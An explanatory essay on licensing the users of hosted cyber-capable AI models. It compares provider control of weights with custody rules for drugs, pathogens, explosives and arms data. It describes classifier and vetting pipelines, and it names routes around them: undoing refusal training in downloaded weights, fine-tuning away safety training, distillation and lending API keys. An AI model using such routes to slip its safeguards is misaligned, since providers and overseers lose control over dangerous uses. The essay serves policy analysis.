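# Hosted AI models as a form of custody: what licensing users can control, and what is lost when weights spread

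## What is being controlled: models, weights and access

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its provider controls. Users send it requests over the internet and get answers, but never receive a copy of the model. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models mostly reach the public this way. Other developers publish their models for download, and anyone with enough computing power can then run the copy, alter it and pass it on.

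The difference matters for computer security because some hosted models can now find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Their providers limit the riskier capabilities to users they have vetted, which resembles licensing. Governments already license people to handle dangerous drugs, pathogens and weapons, and those licences work largely because somebody controls who physically holds the item. The user of a hosted model holds only an account. How far anyone could license the users of cyber-capable models therefore depends on whether a provider's control over its own computers can substitute for control over physical possession.

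### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. This uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the resulting weights fit in a file.

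Running a model, which engineers call inference, takes much less work than training it. A computer loads the weights, passes the user's request through the network and produces an answer. Larger models still need powerful hardware, but anyone who has the weights avoids the cost of training.

The products people use contain more than weights. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface and other software. A common addition is a safety classifier, a system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier is not part of the model's weights, so a copy of the weights does not include it.

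Developers can share a model in several ways, which Bengio and colleagues arrange from fully closed to fully open:

| Level of access | What the user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the developer keeps the model for itself | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one application, such as a chat service | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests to the model from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
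| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model by further training | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights for download | Run and alter the model on the user's own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, training data and code | Also study and rerun the training, sometimes under terms that restrict use | BLOOM (BigScience) |

A customer's software sends requests to a hosted model through an application programming interface (API). Whether a person types into a chat window or a program sends ten thousand requests through the API makes little difference to control, since the model runs on the provider's computers either way. Control changes when users can download the model. People often call downloadable models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate because most developers who publish the weights keep back the training code and data. Some developers attach a licence to the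 file, which here means a set of terms for using it, not a permit that an authority grants to a person.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an AI model as both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and share, and a tool. A developer can release the file, or keep it and let people use the tool. Releasing only part of the information rarely works as a compromise. Microsoft researchers feared that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A developer who keeps the file and provides access to the tool can instead allow some uses, refuse others and change the rules later.

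### One request, sent to two places

Suppose an engineer's company has patched CVE-2025-55182, a critical flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. She wants to check that the patch works. The most direct test is to run a proof of concept, a small program that exploits the flaw, against the patched server.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) contains almost exactly this request. On the default version of GPT-5.5, the system flags it as a possible security risk, or the model declines to write the exploit and offers safer help, such as a scanner that checks for affected versions. A user whom OpenAI has vetted gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and written instructions. If that user then asks the model to run the exploit against a live website, it declines again and proposes checks on systems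 the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under stronger verification, builds the live attack. (In the demonstration it tried the attack only on the local practice server.)

Each of these levels is an access tier, which determines which model a user gets and which requests it will carry out. OpenAI says it did not intend this first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, and trained it mainly to be more permissive. Moving up a tier therefore adds little capability. Most of the capability was already in the weights, and the provider decides how much of it users can access. The examples come from a vendor, which presumably picked them because they came out well. They show how the tiers should behave, but not how often they fail to.

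The engineer's request reaches the hosted model through her account, and it can be refused in more than one way. OpenAI trains its models to turn down clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and separately runs classifiers that watch for suspicious activity. A record of the request usually remains. By default, the abuse-monitoring logs for OpenAI's API may hold requests, answers and classifier results for up to 30 days. Some customers get approval to keep their content out of those logs, an arrangement known as zero data retention, which limits what the provider can see of their use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a vetting scheme for security professionals, requires participants to accept data retention, though certain organisations are exempt.

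The provider can also refuse further requests. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw any approval it has given. This power is also of some use against criminals. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts a hosted AI service while it runs to generate code that evades antivirus software. Bengio and colleagues note that providers can disrupt this malware by suspending the attacker's account. Malware with a built-in model would avoid that problem, but at the start of 2026 capable models were still too large to embed.

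Now suppose she sends the request to a model she has downloaded and runs on her own machine or a rented one. The developer does not see the request. No log exists unless she keeps one, and a classifier runs only if she installs it. The only remaining safeguard is any training to refuse such requests, which a user with the skill and motive can undo. The developer cannot stop her next request by closing her account, because she does not need one. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, which deters casual users, but it cannot remove copies that people have already made. Bengio and colleagues point out that a provider can fix a hole in its safeguards for every user of a hosted model, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish an update and hope that people adopt it.

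The engineer has a legitimate reason to prefer the download, because it lets her avoid sending details of her company's weak points to another firm, though an attacker gets the same privacy. The engineer may also get a weaker model, since the best closed models were still ahead of the best open-weight ones in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the gap was less than a year.

Developers can build some controls into the weights that users download. Shevlane describes weights that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key, and others that stop working properly if anyone alters them. He still considers it difficult to control software on somebody else's computer, and thinks hosting is better suited to that control.

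### Repair and attack use the same skill

An attacker could send the engineer's request word for word. Someone repairing a system has to find the flaw, work out whether it is exploitable and confirm that the fix closes it. An attacker needs the first two steps as well, which is why people call cyber ability dual-use.

There is evidence that AI can help both defenders and attackers. In a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as some they had not planted. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues, who describe both cases, warn that broad restrictions on such abilities could slow defenders.

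When Anthropic restored access to its Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026, it published how its classifiers sort security work. Developing ransomware and most other malware counts as prohibited use, because it helps attackers far more than defenders. Secure coding, log analysis and the repair of known flaws count as benign. Anthropic splits the cases in between by risk. Scanning publicly accessible systems is low-risk. Writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's consent, are high-risk, even though security professionals do both as ordinary work. Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful cases is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

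A classifier cannot reliably detect either of those things from the text of a request. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block the high-risk group for everyone until it had better ways to limit access to trusted users, and it set the classifier cautiously enough to also stop a large share of low-risk requests. The practical reason to look at the user as well as the request is that, without some knowledge of the user, the provider must refuse legitimate users in order to refuse malicious ones.

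Knowing who a user is doesn't reveal what they intend to do. OpenAI forbids dual-use work done with malicious intent, but an identity check can establish someone's name and employer without establishing their plans. The line between restricted and permitted work also moves. Anthropic wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but to let it find flaws that those models could find anyway, so less remains worth restricting as the other models improve.

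### Licensing someone who holds nothing

Custody is control over a dangerous item by a known, accountable holder who decides who may reach it. It includes keeping others out, identifying users, accounting for the item, controlling transfers, and withdrawing or recovering it. User licensing allows only approved people or organisations to use something, subject to conditions, and the licensing body can withdraw its approval. In the older regimes, the licensed user usually also has custody of the item. With a hosted model, the provider has custody and the user has permission to request outputs.

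On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national could have its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic responded by cutting off access for everybody. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the requirement unprecedented because it covered providing access to the models as well as the models themselves.

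The relevant rule for foreigners inside the United States depends on whether technology is "released" to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay written while the order was in force, explains why that word is a poor fit for a chat with a model. An Anthropic employee who works with the weights probably does receive the technology, but a customer who sends a prompt and reads a reply sees neither the weights nor the source code. The Commerce Department's export bureau had said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, and it had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. The essay answers that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct an ordinary program's readable source code from the version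 that machines execute, yet the rule excludes the machine version.

The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing another controlled item. The June order named the models rather than relying on that theory. But the suggestion is relevant to the engineer's case, because she leaves with a working exploit on her disk that the provider cannot control. Users of a hosted model keep its answers even though they do not receive its weights.

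Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It did not have to settle whether access is an export. Lawmakers have meanwhile tried to write access into the law directly. U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill the House has passed, would define "remote access" as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. In November the administration issued a rule with a similar aim for advanced chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and some other countries must now identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule covers chips and servers, but its requirement that whoever houses the machine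 know who is using it would carry over to models.

This suggests that the equivalent of the locked-up item might be the weights, which the provider holds. A user's licence would then be permission to have the provider run the model on the user's behalf, and its force would come from the provider's ability to refuse. Shevlane notes a precedent in laboratories that print DNA to order, which keep the equipment and screen customers' requests.

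### Users, developers and releases

Arguments about "licensing AI" often fail to distinguish between control over users, developers and releases. A licence for users determines who may use a model and for what. A licence for developers would determine who may build or operate one, perhaps on condition that they test it and guard the weights. Control over a release determines whether the developer of a particular model may publish its weights, or offer the model at all. The June order mixed all three, since it was addressed to one developer and applied to named models, and its purpose was to sort users by nationality.

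Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, separates them with a comparison to cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and bars hold licences they can lose. Buytaert, who founded the web publishing software Drupal, strongly supports open weights. He would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or something comparable, much easier than existing tools do, and if the block would meaningfully reduce the danger. He excludes ordinary fraud and abuse, and much computer crime would also fall short of catastrophic harm. Under his test, a government might therefore have no grounds to stop the release of a model whose users it wanted to license.

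The car comparison also poses a problem for the idea that licences need custody, since driving licences work tolerably well although millions of people keep cars at home. Those licences can be enforced because driving happens on public roads, where the police can stop a car and ask for papers. A downloaded model runs on a private machine, where there is no similar check. A government could still require a licence by law and punish unlicensed users it caught some other way, but nobody could block them at the moment of use. The provider of a hosted model can do that, but only as long as the weights do not get out.

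## How licences for drugs, pathogens and weapons depend on possession

American law checks people when they try to obtain drugs, pathogens or explosives, and makes a named holder responsible for the item from then on. The check comes this early because nobody patrols the places where people misuse these items the way police patrol the roads.

### Controlled drugs

Everyone who makes, distributes, dispenses, imports or exports a controlled drug must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). RAPS (2012), a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists retail pharmacies, hospitals, clinics, teaching institutions and individual practitioners among those who must register. Patients don't have to register, because the law lets them keep what a practitioner has prescribed. Everyone who handles the drug commercially before it reaches the patient holds a registration that the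 DEA can revoke.

The controls are tightest for drugs in Schedules I and II, which include heroin and opioid painkillers such as oxycodone. A pharmacy orders oxycodone on an official form, on paper or electronically, and the supplier may ship only to a registered buyer. Both keep a record of the order. The pharmacy then locks the drug in a sturdy cabinet or scatters it among its ordinary stock to make it hard for a thief to find. It counts its controlled drugs when it first opens and at least once every two years afterwards. If the DEA has revoked someone's registration, the pharmacy generally can't give that person a job with access to the drugs.

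Federal regulations (eCFR) give a pharmacy one business day to notify the DEA in writing of a theft or "significant loss" of drugs. A detailed report follows on a separate form. The DEA (2023) acknowledged that its rules had never set a deadline for that form, and the Pennsylvania Medical Society (2023) told its members that they now had 45 days to submit it. Whether a loss is significant depends partly on local trends and on how likely the missing drug is to be diverted, meaning passed to someone without approval. The DEA's *Theft or Loss Q&A* makes the supplier responsible for reporting drugs lost in transit between two registered holders.

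A pharmacy that loses its registration has to surrender its order forms too. The DEA can tell it to hand over its remaining stock or place the stock under seal.

### Pathogens and toxins

The federal list of "select agents and toxins" includes the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the anthrax bacterium, ricin and botulinum neurotoxin. Under the rules in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, a laboratory needs a certificate of registration before it may possess, use or transfer any of them. The certificate lasts up to three years and covers specific agents and activities at one physical location, which can be as small as a room.

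Even in a registered laboratory, each person who will have access to the agents needs individual approval. The Attorney General first carries out a security risk assessment, and the health or agriculture department then approves or refuses the person. Officials can later revoke the approval, for instance if an intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of working for a foreign power. The rules define access as possession of the agent or "the ability to gain possession" of it, so a technician who can open the freezer where it is stored needs approval even if she never opens it.

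Security requirements increase with the danger of the agent. Every registered laboratory has to secure its freezers and forbid staff to share keycards or passwords. The most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola, are classed as Tier 1. A laboratory that holds a Tier 1 agent must put at least three barriers between an outsider and the agent. It must also establish that guards or police can arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or build barriers strong enough to delay an intruder until they arrive. Smallpox requires a fourth barrier, as well as guards on site at all times and a Top Secret clearance for anyone who works with the virus unescorted.

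A laboratory normally needs official approval for each shipment of an agent, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The approval expires after 30 days, or immediately if the facts behind it change. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and report a package that is more than 48 hours late. Laboratories must also record who took material out of storage and when, what they used it for, and who entered the area. They must report a theft or loss immediately, even if the material has since been found. If officials revoke a laboratory's registration, the laboratory must stop work, secure the material and follow instructions for disposing of it.

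### Explosives and arms exports

Manufacturers, importers and dealers in explosives need a licence from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and other buyers need a permit. Employees who possess explosives must also pass an ATF background check, according to a compliance guide from PolicyRisk. Licence and permit holders keep the explosives in magazines, which are secure stores built to federal standards.

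The record-keeping rules for explosives are stricter than those for pharmacies. Under ATF's *Daily summary of magazine transactions*, the holder must record by the close of the next business day how much of each brand entered and left each magazine, and how much remains. Anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock must tell the ATF and the local authorities within 24 hours. Their report includes the quantity and type of explosive. The ATF also asks for the manufacturer's date and shift code, if known, which can help link recovered explosives to the missing batch.

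Someone who accepts a licence also accepts more liability for what happens to the licensed item. Under the federal rule, copied in CustomsMobile's *Failure to report theft or loss*, any person who fails to report a theft or loss from their stock faces up to one year in prison, while a licence or permit holder who fails to report a theft faces up to five.

The State Department runs a separate regime for arms exports, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. (The June order against Anthropic came under the Commerce Department's export rules instead.) Companies that make or export items on the US Munitions List register with the department and normally need a licence to export them. An application identifies the item, the foreign buyer, the end user and the intended use. The buyer can't resell the item or put it to a different use without the department's consent, and for more sensitive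 equipment the buyer signs a certificate promising not to. Once the item is abroad, American officials can't inspect it at will, so they depend on the buyer's promise, occasional checks and the threat of refusing later sales.

### Five functions of custody

A dangerous item can reach the wrong person in several ways. A burglar can steal it, a buyer can lie about who he is, an employee can take a little at a time, or an approved holder can pass it on. Somebody who deserved approval last year may also no longer deserve it. Each route requires a different control, and together these controls are the five functions of custody.

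| Function | Controlled drugs | Select agents and toxins | Explosives and arms exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping others out | Locked cabinets, or stock scattered to frustrate thieves | Locked freezers, barriers, alarms | Secure magazines |
| Identifying users | Registration of handlers; prescriptions for patients | Registration of the laboratory; risk assessment of each person | Licences and permits; employee checks; a named foreign end user |
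| Accounting for the item | Stock counts, dispensing records, loss reports | Storage and entry records, loss reports | Daily totals for each magazine, loss reports |
| Controlling transfers | Order forms between registered parties | Official approval of each shipment | Sales to licence and permit holders; export licences and limits on resale |
| Withdrawing or recovering it | Revocation; surrender or sealing of stock | Revocation; disposal on official instructions | Revocation; seizure or forfeiture |

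Different parties can perform these functions. A pharmacist keeps the tablets, while the DEA decides whether the pharmacist may keep them. The regulations also connect the functions. When a laboratory revokes a researcher's permission, it also has to change who can open the freezer, or the revocation has little effect.

### The arithmetic that reveals a theft

Accounting can expose a failure in one of the other functions. It relies on an equation that any shopkeeper would recognise:

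**opening stock + receipts − amounts dispensed or destroyed = closing stock**

The ATF's daily summary applies this equation to each magazine. To see how it works for drugs, suppose a pharmacy begins the month with 1,200 oxycodone tablets. It receives 500 more, dispenses 1,130 against prescriptions and sends 20 expired tablets for destruction. The expected closing stock is:

1,200 + 500 − 1,130 − 20 = 550 tablets

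The pharmacist counts 490 tablets, 60 fewer than expected. This doesn't prove theft, because someone could have miscounted or the supplier could have sent too few. But a recount also gives 490, the supplier's record shows 500 tablets shipped, the delivery was sealed and complete, and the prescriptions on file add up to exactly 1,130. The people who could reach the cabinet are now suspects, and security footage shows one of them pocketing a bottle.

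A clever thief would also alter the records. He could enter 60 extra tablets as dispensed, but no prescription would support the entry. He could steal them from the delivery and record only 440 received, but the supplier's copy would still show 500. The equation works best when someone other than the thief holds a second record, which is one reason order forms still matter after delivery.

The method has limits for drugs too. A pharmacy that counts its stock only every two years may not discover a theft for a long time, and daily records shorten the delay only if somebody compares them with the actual stock. The equation also doesn't track drugs after they are dispensed, so the pharmacy's books still balance if a patient sells her tablets to a neighbour.

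Small discrepancies can also be normal. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) explains that nuclear facilities lose some material in industrial processes and record it as "material unaccounted for". A thief who takes less than the usual loss might therefore go unnoticed. But the theft still reduces the facility's stock, and nuclear material can't grow back to replace what was taken.

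### Pathogens can grow back

Suppose a laboratory has 20 vials of a dangerous bacterium. A researcher opens one, removes a speck too small to measure and puts the vial back. The opening stock was 20 vials, nobody delivered or destroyed any, and the closing stock is 20, so the records balance even though the researcher now has what she needs to grow more.

Someone could grow large volumes of a microorganism from a single cell within hours or a day, according to the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies. Its committee concluded that counting vials creates a false sense of security. It recommended that laboratories record which agents they have, where they store them, who has access to them and when, and what they intend to do with them. The committee would still use counts for shipments between laboratories. It also accepted measurements of toxins, because toxins are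 chemicals and don't reproduce.

Current rules partly follow this distinction. A laboratory tracks the amount of each toxin, for example in milligrams, and updates the figure after every use. For a living agent in long-term storage, it records the number of containers it acquired, not the number of organisms inside. In one example from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012, last revised 2022), a researcher takes a vial out of storage, uses it to start several tubes of broth and puts it back, which leaves the laboratory with the original vial and several new cultures.

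The laboratory may not have to inventory those cultures while they are multiplying, because the guidance treats material in an ongoing experiment as working stock and requires an inventory only for long-term storage. As a rough guide, material that nobody has touched for 30 days counts as stored. Working stock must still stay in a registered location, and only approved people may handle it.

Vial counts are still used for archived stocks. Laboratories can put tamper-proof seals on containers they seldom open, but the Federal Select Agent Program warns that inspectors may still require them to open any or all of these containers and count every vial. This seems reasonable, but limited. A count can reveal that a whole vial is missing, and a broken seal shows that someone opened a container, but neither will detect a speck taken during an authorised experiment.

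Even perfect security in every laboratory would block only some ways of obtaining pathogens. Many pathogens live in nature, and the rules exclude them while they remain there undisturbed. Scientists also rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus after recovering its genetic sequence, and the list includes the reconstructed forms. The rules cover genetic molecules that can produce an infectious listed virus, but not a sequence stored in a computer file.

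### The anthrax letters of 2001

In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland received the strain, and laboratories around the world later obtained it.

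Because so many laboratories held the strain legitimately, checking which one was missing anthrax would not have reliably identified the source. The FBI collected samples from laboratories that held the strain and compared their genetic mutations with those in the letters. The comparison pointed to RMR-1029, a flask that had been at Fort Detrick since 1997. Bruce Ivins, an army scientist, controlled it. In February 2010 the Justice Department announced its conclusion that he had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in 2008, before any trial. Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011) reported for ABC News, in *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11*, that he maintained his innocence until his death.

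The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask but did not prove it. Some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not explored that possibility rigorously. Imprecise sampling instructions had also weakened the collection of comparison samples. The committee took no position on anyone's guilt and did not review the rest of the criminal evidence. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the panel had criticised the strength of the scientific claims without contradicting the FBI's conclusion about Ivins.

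The committee found that the flask was not the immediate source of the powder in the letters. If the powder originally came from the flask, somebody took seed material, grew more bacteria in one or more separate steps and purified the result. The quantity missing from the flask, which a stock count would measure, therefore need not have resembled the quantity in the letters. The committee couldn't tell how long the growth and purification took, and its estimates ranged from two or three days to several months.

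If the FBI was right about Ivins, access control also had a weakness, because he was allowed to work with the flask. A list of authorised people can narrow an investigation, but investigators can't tell from it which of them is lying about an experiment. The FBI spent 600,000 investigator hours on the case and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. If the FBI was wrong, the powder came from another culture or another person, and the genetic comparison didn't establish which.

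The case predates today's rules, so it does not show how well they work. Before the attacks, federal law regulated transfers of these agents but had no general system for registering possession. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002) created one in December 2002. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must now also assess people's suitability before giving them access, continue to monitor it, and train staff to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues. These measures are meant to reduce the risk from approved insiders, who already have legitimate access despite locks and registration.

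Some people proposed a stronger measure from nuclear weapons security, in which one person works while another watches. The heads of the major high-containment laboratories objected that an extra person in the room could make accidents more likely. The National Research Council's 2009 committee also doubted that an observer would notice the theft of a tiny sample. It preferred entry and exit logs with electronic identity cards, which record who was in the room but not whether anyone took a sample out.

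### Technical data can be copied

US arms export law depends less on physical possession, because it controls information as well as weapons. This information, called "technical data", includes blueprints, plans and instructions for designing, making, operating or repairing military equipment. A company generally needs permission to send such data abroad or to show it to a foreign person inside the United States.

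An engineer who emails a missile drawing to an unapproved buyer keeps the drawing, so a company audit the next morning would find every file present. The stock equation doesn't work for files, because the number of copies can increase without any delivery and the original remains after a theft. The ATF describes a loss of explosives as a case in which the holder has unintentionally lost possession, care or control of them and can't account for their absence, but a drawing stolen by copying is still in the holder's files.

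The State Department can still attach conditions to the licence, demand records, punish violations and require the company to identify the recipient before sending anything. These controls depend on the sender applying for a licence. They work reasonably well on a defence contractor with government contracts and a lot to lose. They are weaker against an employee who secretly copies the file, and weaker still against a foreign recipient who passes it on.

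In 2020 the department changed its rules so that a company may send unclassified technical data across borders without an export licence if it encrypts the data end to end and meets other conditions, including limits on where the data may be stored. Giving a foreign person the password or key that opens the data still requires authorisation. The encrypted copy can be stored on a server abroad because control now depends on who has the key. Once a recipient opens the file and saves a readable version, taking back the key does not stop them from using that version.

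Publication is harder to undo. The arms regulations exclude information already in the public domain, and free-speech law restricts how far the government can control published code. Published information also differs in practice, because licensing can control who gets a file only while somebody can still refuse to hand it over.

### What needs a scarce object, and what needs a gate

Licensing for tablets and explosives depends mostly on possession. Licensing for living pathogens depends on it only partly, and control of technical data depends mainly on who can access a readable copy.

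Identifying users is the control least weakened when an item can be copied. A laboratory can still check a researcher before she enters, and an exporter can still check a buyer before sending a drawing. Keeping others out also works, provided someone controls access to every copy. If that control fails, scarcity limits the damage. A thief who takes 60 tablets can't use them to make more, but one who takes a live culture or a drawing can, and the owner may not know that anything has happened.

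Accounting involves two tasks. One is working out what is missing, which is possible only if a missing item leaves a measurable gap. The other is recording who had access, when and for what purpose, which requires only an entrance that people can't avoid. In effect, the National Research Council advises laboratories to put less effort into finding what is missing and more into recording access. However, an access record can't prove that nobody left with a copy.

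Officials can approve or refuse a transfer of almost anything, as long as the holder asks them, but an unreported transfer is much easier to catch when it leaves the sender with less. Of these controls, withdrawal depends most on scarcity. A laboratory can cancel a keycard in minutes, but recovering a pathogen or a drawing means finding every copy, and an order to destroy the stock won't eliminate a culture that somebody grew in secret.

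Model weights are more like a weapon's design drawing than a drug tablet, because someone can copy them without removing the original. Finding the original still on the provider's computers therefore doesn't rule out theft. But if the provider keeps the weights to itself, users have to go through it for every new answer. It can refuse those requests, but it can't control what users do with answers they already have, just as a pharmacist can refuse a refill but can't control what happens to tablets already dispensed.

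## How a hosted model controls each use, and where that control leaks

The provider of a hosted model can decide on each request separately. Software makes most of these decisions through a series of checks that starts before the user types anything.

### The path of a request

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example now works at a firm that tests its clients' security, and the firm wants to use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates it "Critical", the highest cyber rating in its safety framework, and offers it only through Daybreak, a programme for vetted security teams. The firm must therefore pass checks on its identity and account security before the engineer can send the model anything.

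Approval covers only a specific organisation and project, according to OpenAI's guide for API customers, *Cybersecurity checks*, so the engineer can't use the model from her personal account. For GPT-6 Cyber, the firm must also list the network addresses its requests will come from. Her request from the office goes through, but if a thief steals the firm's API key (the password its software uses) and tries it from another network, the request should fail.

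Safety classifiers then screen the request. NeuralTrust, a security company that summarised OpenAI's documentation for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, describes two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policy, blocks responses that violate it. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether it can continue.

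The engineer sees an answer, a refusal or an error message, which can cut an answer off halfway. With GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model, OpenAI instead rerouted some flagged requests to a different model. *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's guide to that arrangement, said affected users could regain access by joining the company's vetting scheme.

If suspicious activity from the firm passes certain thresholds, OpenAI can suspend access for seven days. If the firm has given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend one person, after warnings and a human review; otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. OpenAI acknowledges it is still calibrating these systems and that they will sometimes flag legitimate defensive work. A customer who objects can contact support instead of waiting for the suspension to end.

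OpenAI has published one test that gives a rough idea of how much each level of permission changes. It covered high-risk requests, such as developing exploit chains or bypassing a login. Shivam, in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, reports that the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2% for users in Daybreak's lower tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work and reserved for the higher tier, completed 95%. On these requests, the lower tier's permission made little difference, and nearly all of the change came from access to a different model. The figures are OpenAI's own, and they measure how often a model complies, not how often the checks stop an attacker.

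### Structured access

This arrangement follows Shevlane's 2022 theory of "structured access". The developer lets users interact with an AI system under controls meant to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by altering the system or building another one like it.

Shevlane uses the term "use controls" for rules about who may use a system and for what. A developer can build some of these controls into the software, while others are procedural. To keep a language model from diagnosing patients, for example, a developer could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet users and reject those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. Hosting makes procedural controls practical because the developer can watch for violations and block violators. OpenAI used procedural controls for GPT-3, one of its early language models. It treated some uses, such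 as keyword extraction, as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

The other aim requires what Shevlane calls modification and reproduction controls. The simplest are keeping the weights and training code secret and defending the developer's servers. The developer can also cap the number of queries, partly to stop users from training a rival model on the answers. Use controls depend on these measures, because a developer gains little from rejecting an applicant who can download the model or retrain it to drop its restrictions.

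Modification is a weak point even when the weights stay on the provider's computers, because some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite research in which a team used a closed model's fine-tuning service to remove its safety training. They argue that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the result, while the developer of an open-weight model can do neither. They seem right about revocation, but detection depends on how carefully the provider examines what its customers train.

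Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. Publishing only part of a system, as Microsoft's researchers did with DialoGPT, can't separate good uses from bad ones, because users either know too little to operate the technology or know enough to use it however they like.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies that also want to sell the service. Shevlane replies that governments could set the rules and leave companies to apply them, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. He adds that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it, but no say over how others use it. Public control is therefore possible under structured access, but the company makes the rules until a government does.

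### Hosting against the five functions of custody

A hosted service protects its accounts and its model weights separately, unlike a pharmacy, where anyone who gets past the lock can take the drugs. Someone who steals a customer's key can send requests as that customer, but still can't download the model.

A provider can identify its customers well, but the individual people using the model less reliably. It can check an organisation's documents when the organisation applies, and its key and network address at each request, but it can't see who is at the keyboard. If a firm has 200 analysts behind one connection, OpenAI relies on the firm to give each a different identifier, and a careless or dishonest firm could assign the identifiers wrongly.

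A provider can count requests more precisely than a pharmacist counts tablets. Suppose a firm sends 10,000 requests in a month. The provider answers 9,700, blocks 180 and returns technical errors for the remaining 120:

9,700 + 180 + 120 = 10,000 requests

The books balance, but they would also balance if one of the 9,700 answers had given a criminal a working exploit. Harm depends little on the number of requests, since an honest review of a large program might take thousands, while a single request might produce a dangerous answer. A provider's log is therefore more like the access records that the National Research Council recommended for pathogens than like a stock count. It shows which account made each request and when, but the provider can find out what the user wanted only if it has kept the text.

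A host can easily keep users from transferring the model itself, because serving an answer doesn't send them the weights. Access is easier to pass on. A firm could lend its key to an unapproved partner, or an analyst could ask the model questions for a friend. OpenAI's network restrictions make it harder to lend a key, but they don't stop the analyst, because the questions still come from an approved person at an approved location.

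Hosting has its clearest advantage when a provider withdraws access. The user has no copy of the model to hand back, whereas a pharmacy that loses its registration still has tablets on the shelf until somebody seals or collects them. Toh and Jain note that a provider can also slow down a user's requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards or retire the model. It can therefore correct a decision that turned out badly, which matters because, as Shevlane points out, developers struggle to forecast a technology's effects before releasing it.

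The speed at which access can be cut off also hurts honest users when a provider or a government makes a mistake. Defenders lost Fable and Mythos along with everyone else when Anthropic cut off all access in June 2026. A security team that depends on a hosted model has no reserve, whereas a hospital whose drug supplier loses its licence can use its remaining stock for a while.

### A working exploit is a file

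If OpenAI suspends the engineer's account, the exploit she has already saved will still work. It is an ordinary file that she can copy, email or sell, and it runs without the model.

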